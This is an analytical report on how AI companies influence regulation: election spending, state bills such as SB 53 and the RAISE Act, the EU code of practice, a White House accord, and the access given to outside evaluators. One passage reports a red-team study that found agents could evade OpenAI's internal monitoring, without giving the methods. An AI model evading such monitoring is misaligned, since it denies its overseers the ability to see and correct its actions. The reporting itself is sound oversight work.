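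The cryptocurrency industry had shown how to use a super PAC in 2024. Its main one, Fairshake, built up a very large fund, punished candidates who wanted stricter rules and rewarded allies in both parties. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from legislators' fear of it. If so, a super PAC can influence legislators without spending anything in their races.

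Two political networks focused on AI adopted this approach, with different aims. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws. Public First launched a few months later to counter it, and says it supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor to Public First. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

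Estimates of the total depend on what is counted. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors by September. White counts spending instead, and gives a figure of $250 million for crypto and AI groups combined. Crypto accounted for $170 million of that, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. Some of the contributions had not yet been spent. Leading the Future had $34 million on hand in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

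The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress in Manhattan. They spent more on this primary than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Bores lost the primary in June.

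After that the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI and its data centres had become. The side that crypto and AI groups backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the vote, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In South Carolina, AI groups spent nearly $4.1 million backing the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

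Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First's own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost, but the Republican it supported with $960,000 in an Alabama primary lost the general election. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

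The money may still have had influence despite these losses. Legislators who watched the Bores race learned that sponsoring an AI safety bill could bring millions of dollars in advertising against them, and the South Carolina result doesn't change that. But they also learned in November that an AI super PAC's support might not keep them from losing.

### Agenda-setting and research funding

Companies set the agenda when they get officials and journalists to start from their description of a problem, often without paying anyone in government. Opponents of state AI laws, for example, call them a "patchwork" and say they help China. Leading the Future said that New York's bill would "open the door for China to win the global race". A legislator who accepts this framing will ask how to make the rules uniform before asking what they should require.

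Technology companies supply journalists with people to quote. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the New York Times' AI coverage in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. These figures suggest that a busy legislator is most likely to read the companies' account of AI. They don't show that the coverage was wrong, and a story about a company's new model will naturally quote the company.

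Technology companies give universities money, data and computing power for research, and in return get recruits, goodwill and some say over which questions researchers study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* by Abdalla and Abdalla, first released in 2020, is the best-known early study of this funding, which it compared with the tobacco industry's funding of academics. It found that at four leading North American universities, more than half of the AI faculty who disclosed their funding had received some from large technology companies. The study showed that these financial ties existed, but not that they biased findings. Its comparison with tobacco is an argument about how such ties could influence research.

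Birhane and colleagues describe closer ties between companies and academics in more recent years. Some academics draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Companies also sponsor doctoral programmes, joint grants and the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published Birhane and colleagues' paper. Control over computing power may matter as much as grants do, because researchers often cannot study the largest models without a developer's help.

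Companies can fund think tanks too. US law generally doesn't require think tanks to name their donors, so this money is much harder to add up than lobbying or super PAC spending.

### Technical information

Officials get much of their knowledge of AI from the companies that build it, so those companies can influence what officials think is feasible. Critics of the industry worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it.

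*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in written comments to federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter.

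Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet gone through peer review. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

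Besides commenting on proposed rules, companies reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press. Citations are also an imperfect measure of the information companies provide. A developer can tell an agency how an unreleased model behaves without citing anything, and a university usually has no way to check. A comment can also receive attention without having much effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

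### A catalogue of tactics

Birhane and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to list the ways AI companies influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil. The resulting taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

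The team then applied the taxonomy to 100 news articles. They took 25 from a set that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, most often in the public debate and evasion of the law categories. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15.

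The counts of how often each mechanism appeared are less reliable than the list of mechanisms. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. The counts also depended heavily on the source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, probably because wire services rarely report private lobbying.

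The taxonomy is also very wide, including hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and disputing how copyright law applies. None of these would establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence that policy moved against the public interest. Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", but they also conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. A catalogue of tactics cannot support that conclusion on its own.

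### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

A better way to judge influence is to track how a bill changes. The fight over state AI safety laws began in California in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and included stricter liability rules than any that followed.

Anthropic's requests on California's SB 1047 are unusually well documented. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator and to penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe, rather than for poor precautions beforehand. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, adopted much of what Anthropic asked for in August. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. A total of 165 companies and organisations formally opposed the bill, and Newsom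 vetoed it in September.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, concentrated on transparency. The draft that California State Assembly committee staff analysed in July 2025 required annual audits by outside firms of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Legislators removed the audit requirement in the last weeks before passage. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July draft had required developers to report any theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that could lead to safety risks, but the final version requires a report only if the theft leads to injury or death.

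It's hard to tell who asked for these changes. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in discussions. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, the senator's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions", and the legislature refused a request for the correspondence. Two requests are easier to trace. Gizmodo reported that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue got lighter duties partly because the technology industry asked for them. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that compliance with federal or international frameworks count as compliance with state rules.

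New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Legislators received 79 letters about it, 73 of them in favour. But a New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can make signing conditional on "chapter amendments" that the legislature passes afterwards. This gave opponents six more months to oppose it. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs.

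In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with that of California's law, according to two sources who had seen the proposal and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Before Hochul signed the act on 19 December, legislators won some concessions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended version she signed in March 2026 still "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

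| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered by the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| When developers must report incidents | On evidence of increased risk | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |
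| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The industry clearly benefited from this. Its opponents lost the audits in California, and California's weaker text then replaced most of New York's. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act with Bores, told the San Francisco Public Press that they had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

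The evidence that developers dictated the result is weaker. Neither the newspaper nor Lapowsky reported that any developer had asked for the whole text to be replaced. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had wanted, and that the group preferred some of the original wording. People on both sides also helped Hochul raise campaign money. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her nearly $250,000 while the bill awaited her decision, and Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

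### Developers on opposite sides

Public First and its donors put money behind AI regulation, so the chief executive of a group that campaigns for AI safety rules exaggerated in telling the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic was also the first large developer to endorse SB 53, a few days before the final vote, KQED reported. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Meta called the law a positive step only after Newsom had signed it.

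A company that supports a law may also have helped shape it. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53 before endorsing it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues from the right that big companies don't need to capture AI regulations because they are already the "father of the regulations". The charge seems too sweeping for a bill that most of the industry's trade groups fought. But it does fit SB 53 in one respect, because the bill wrote into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Wiener presents this as an advantage in his press release on the California State Senate's website.

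## How much of AI safety regulation do the developers write and check themselves?

Developers write most of the detailed safety rules that apply to their own models, can change those rules, and usually choose who checks them. SB 53 turned developers' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal requirement.

A company document becomes a legal standard in stages. The developer writes a framework in which it defines levels of dangerous ability, called thresholds, and promises what it will do when a model reaches them. A law or code then requires the developer to publish the framework and follow it. The developer may amend it later, and an assessor, often one the developer picked, checks compliance.

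Safety-framework capture occurs when a developer gains decisive say over the content, amendment or checking of the safety rules it must follow. This can happen without anyone influencing an official, because legislators may have given the developer that say deliberately and for good reasons. The developer may write strict rules and follow them, but they stay strict only as long as it wants them to.

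Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer chose that threshold, designed the test and decides whether the model has passed. If a valuable new model comes close to the threshold, the company can add the safeguards, delay the release or move the threshold. The laws differ in how far anyone outside the company could stop it from moving the threshold.

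### What California's law fixes

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment and the risks of models used only inside the company. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves most of the content to the developer, which must describe how it "approaches" each subject and chooses its own thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for legislators, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires companies to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

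SB 53 sets some of the rules itself instead of leaving them to the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A company therefore can't define catastrophe so narrowly that none of its models could cause one. The law also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

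The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including one that fails to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that companies could previously drop with little consequence beyond bad publicity. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they are less likely to break a vague or modest commitment than a demanding one, and the law penalises only the breach. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

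Under SB 53, developers can amend their frameworks without anyone's approval, and no official has the power to reject the new version. A company has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently release a model under a new threshold before the public had seen the change.

According to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to disclose how much access each outside assessor got before a model's release, whether the assessor was independent, and how the company had limited the assessor's work or freedom to speak. It would also have banned contracts that stop an assessor from taking certain information to the attorney general. The final law requires only a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved, and its whistleblower provisions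 protect only employees.

The July draft also required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Under the final law, they send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. This is a narrow version of what OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom for.

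### What New York adds

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, lets developers change their frameworks as freely as California's law does, but it differs in ways that could matter in practice. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A developer also needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set its own reasonable schedule.

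The biggest difference between the New York and California laws is the regulator's power to make rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the act, while the California agency has no such broad authority. Large developers must also register with a new office in the department and pay a share of its costs. Unlike an assessor's fee, this payment is compulsory, so a company can't withhold it from an office whose findings it dislikes.

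It's unclear how far New York's new AI oversight office could go in setting safety requirements. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the governor said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A developer would probably object that the power to implement a transparency law doesn't include the power to dictate how models work.

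New York's law as first passed had a stronger outside check. It would have required large developers to hire a third party of their choice every year for an independent compliance audit and to publish a redacted report. The amendments removed this requirement entirely, as Cooley noted.

New York is preparing to enforce what remains of the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and the new office has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The federal campaign against state AI regulation still threatens both states' laws, and DWT considers a legal challenge to them likely.

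### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but describes these duties only in general terms. The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the act, but those that refuse must demonstrate it some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

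Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, appointed by the Commission's AI Office, wrote this code, not the developers. Most were academics and policy researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They produced three drafts before the final version and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups and other researchers. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected to these workshops in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), arguing that the companies got a better hearing than everyone else. The workshops did give developers access in Thompson's sense, but a public body had chosen the people who wrote the code.

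The code still lets each developer define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, as long as it justifies them. But every signatory to the safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must give the AI Office its framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it. It must also report on the risks of each covered model by the time the model goes on the EU market.

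Developers must also have these models tested by independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. They can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are few qualified evaluators.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

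### Anthropic withdraws a promise

A developer can change a central commitment, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version that removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It also said that its test results were less clear than it had assumed in the old policy, so it often couldn't show that a model was either safely below a threshold or definitely above it. It thought that some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from a determined government, were probably beyond what one company could achieve. In the new policy,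 Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

These reasons have some merit, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence over the technology without slowing it down much. But the promise to pause could only matter when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped it as that became more likely. The company's argument about rivals is also a good reason for a law, which could make all developers stop under the same conditions.

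Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53, the California law, so the change did not directly test that law. If the promise had been in that framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### The White House accord

The main federal safety arrangement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

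Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
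3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

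At first the commitments had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal safety teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are due to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The audits have no completion deadline.

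Each company sets its own minimum internal standards, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. An auditor will therefore check controls that the company designed, probably against standards that the company or its competitors wrote. The audit could still reveal a good deal, since a company can fail to meet its own standard, but it won't show whether the standard was high enough.

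The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force also commissioned a risk report from the president's council of science advisers. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies are due to have their minimum standards in place.

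Some of the people involved also have political ties to the president. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't show that anyone bought lenient terms, and companies that gave nothing comparable got the same accord.

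| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds or standards? | Developer | Developer | Developer, covering four required risks | Developers, separately and together |
| Outside assessment | Developer describes its use | Developer describes its use | Required, with exceptions | Promised |
| Who can reject the developer's choices? | Nobody before a breach | Regulator may add rules, within uncertain limits | AI Office, under the AI Act | Nobody outside the company |
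| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published; Commission can enforce the act's duties | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December |

### The terms on which outsiders get in

The terms on which a developer gives outside assessors access determine what they can examine and what the public learns.

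In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

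Like bank examiners, METR's assessors work closely with the company they assess, but they have less authority over it. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't end the examination. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Redactions can legitimately protect trade secrets or keep attackers from learning how to get around a safeguard, but readers can't easily tell whether a company made them for such reasons or to avoid embarrassment. If publication is delayed, a warning may come out only after the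 model has been released.

Evaluators may also depend on developers for money. METR has said that it does not take money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the most obvious reason to please a client, but METR still needs to be invited back. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord may depend on them for both fees and access.

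Assessors working under such terms can still publish unwelcome findings. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns through rewards for successful behaviour, when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This is good evidence that invited assessors can be useful, although it comes from a company that chose to invite them.

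### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also rely on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

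The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter, the three said they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

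The public accounts don't show who is right. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them while trying to make the technology safer. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged violations and decided on the punishment. Even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors, and the assessors may never know what they weren't told.

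SB 53's whistleblower protections would not clearly help in a case like this. They cover safety staff who disclose certain serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. They do not cover disclosures to outside assessors such as METR. An employee who takes a concern to METR therefore has less protection under the act than one who takes it to the state, even though METR may understand it better.

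### The case for letting developers write the rules

Companies wanted this arrangement, but legislators also had good reasons to adopt it. The first is the companies' knowledge of their models. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on regulation. Their report, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, concluded that AI companies have the most complete information about their models' abilities and risks. An official who had never worked with a frontier model might set a threshold that no test could measure, or require a safeguard that doesn't work.

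The experts drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. On this view, the law's most urgent purpose is to get information out of AI developers. A published framework lets outsiders compare developers' promises, and the ban on misleading statements makes it riskier for developers to hide what they know. Legislators can write stricter rules later, once they have better evidence of which would help.

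Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. Newsom argued in his veto message that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself". SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, and the law would not cover it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. A developer can revise its own framework within days of discovering a new danger.

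These are stronger arguments for letting developers draft the rules than for giving them the final say. A regulator could start from a company's framework and reject any threshold it found too lax. Nor does the company's knowledge of its models justify letting it also choose its assessor, or the need for speed justify making safeguards as easy to weaken as to strengthen.

A regulator with the power to make rules could update them faster than a legislature can, as New York's office may try to do. But such a regulator would need enough staff who understand the models to know when a company's threshold is wrong. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

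## Is this influence corruption, or ordinary participation in lawmaking?

Nobody has shown that AI developers broke any law in the fights over SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the US Constitution protects most of what they did. But institutional corruption is usually lawful, so their influence could still have been corrupt. The charge is fairly plausible if corruption requires only a tendency to distort a legislature's procedures, but much weaker if corruption requires proof that developers made the laws worse or that a particular person is to blame.

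### The right to petition

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court has applied it to companies that seek laws to hurt their competitors. In the 1950s, railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking. The firm produced material that seemed to come from independent citizens' groups, and the railroads persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The Court reasoned that representative government depends on people telling officials what they want, and that people often want what benefits them. It held that neither the railroads' selfish motive nor their deceptive publicity made the campaign an antitrust violation.

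*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to the lobbying of executive officials, and a 1972 case confirmed that it covers agencies and courts. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine has an exception for "sham" petitions, such as a string of baseless objections that a company files only to tie up a competitor. A developer that sincerely asks for a testing rule its smaller rivals can't afford to follow is therefore safe from antitrust liability, even if it asked in order to hurt them.

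There are good reasons for this protection. Developers know what a safety test costs and whether it works, and legislators who never heard from them would write worse laws. It would also be hard to write a rule that silenced only developers, because hospitals, unions and civil liberties groups also lobby on AI for things that benefit their members.

However, the Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen or respond to people who petition them. (The EU's treaties, by contrast, require its institutions to maintain a regular dialogue with representative associations.) The Court has also upheld disclosure requirements for lobbyists. A legislature could therefore make its own members publish their meetings with developers without restricting what any developer may say. Such a rule would apply to officials,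 and theories of institutional corruption are mostly about how officials respond to influence.

### What the Supreme Court counts as corruption

Election spending has separate protection. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that companies may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. The majority held that such spending does not corrupt, and added that "ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption". A lower court soon applied this reasoning to donations to groups that only spend independently, which is why super PACs such as Leading the Future and Public First can accept contributions of any size.

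Federal law used to limit one person's total contributions to candidates, parties and committees to $123,200 over two years. In *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission* (2014), an Alabama businessman who wanted to support more candidates challenged this limit, and the Court struck it down, again by five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may restrict contributions only to prevent an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one. In his view, Congress may not restrict them to stop donors from gaining gratitude or access.

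If this definition is right, the access that Thompson treats as the typical advantage in institutional corruption isn't corrupt. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent was closer to Lessig's view. Breyer thought that money corrupts when it breaks the link between what the public says and what its representatives do. The Court once took a wider view too. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), which *Citizens United* later overruled, it upheld a ban on companies using their general funds to support candidates. Néron (2014), in *À quoi sert la conception institutionnelle de la corruption ?*, reads *Austin* as resting on an institutional idea of corruption, because the Court was worried about citizens' political equality rather than traded favours.

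The narrow definition makes more sense as a limit on legislation than as an account of what corruption is. Incumbent legislators write campaign finance laws and have an interest in restricting spending that might unseat them, so a court has reason to demand a definition that is hard to stretch. An ethical judgment about a legislature doesn't carry the same danger, because it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Not all democracies draw the line where the United States does, either. Canada's Supreme Court upheld limits on outside groups' election spending in 2004, partly to keep the wealthy from dominating the debate.

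### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help these allies do what they already wanted to do. A legislator cares about many issues but has limited time and staff. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and information about other members' positions makes it easier to work on one of those issues, so the legislator does more work on it. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, since it is useful only to a legislator who is also willing to put in effort.

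Anthropic's part in SB 53 fits this description well. Scott Wiener wanted an AI safety law before the company offered technical assistance, and nothing about the assistance suggests that he gave up a belief in return for it.

But the subsidy model also implies that lobbying can distort a legislature's work without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a senator would be equally happy to pass a transparency bill or an audit bill, and developers offer expert help only with the transparency bill. The senator will probably get further with that one. No vote has changed, and everyone has acted sincerely, but the organisations that could afford to help have influenced which bill advances.

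Rivalry between developers is another reason to see their lobbying as ordinary politics. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 that a large republic contains so many competing interests that no single one can easily dominate. AI politics has some of this competition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the trade groups of its larger rivals opposed it, and the two AI super PAC networks spent money to counter each other. Officials who hear from both sides can test each side's arguments against the other's.

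This competition helps only where the rivals disagree. Even Anthropic, which was friendlier to SB 1047 than OpenAI, asked for a weaker bill with no new regulator, and its competitors had no reason to object. All developers have an interest in writing their own thresholds, so rivalry between them gives little protection against safety-framework capture.

### Votes, access and small numbers

Research on American campaign money gives some support to both views. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They also argued that companies would have given far more if contributions reliably bought policy. Candidates, parties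 and interest groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 national elections, when the federal government was spending around $2 trillion a year. They concluded that most giving is a way of taking part in politics, much like volunteering or going to a rally.

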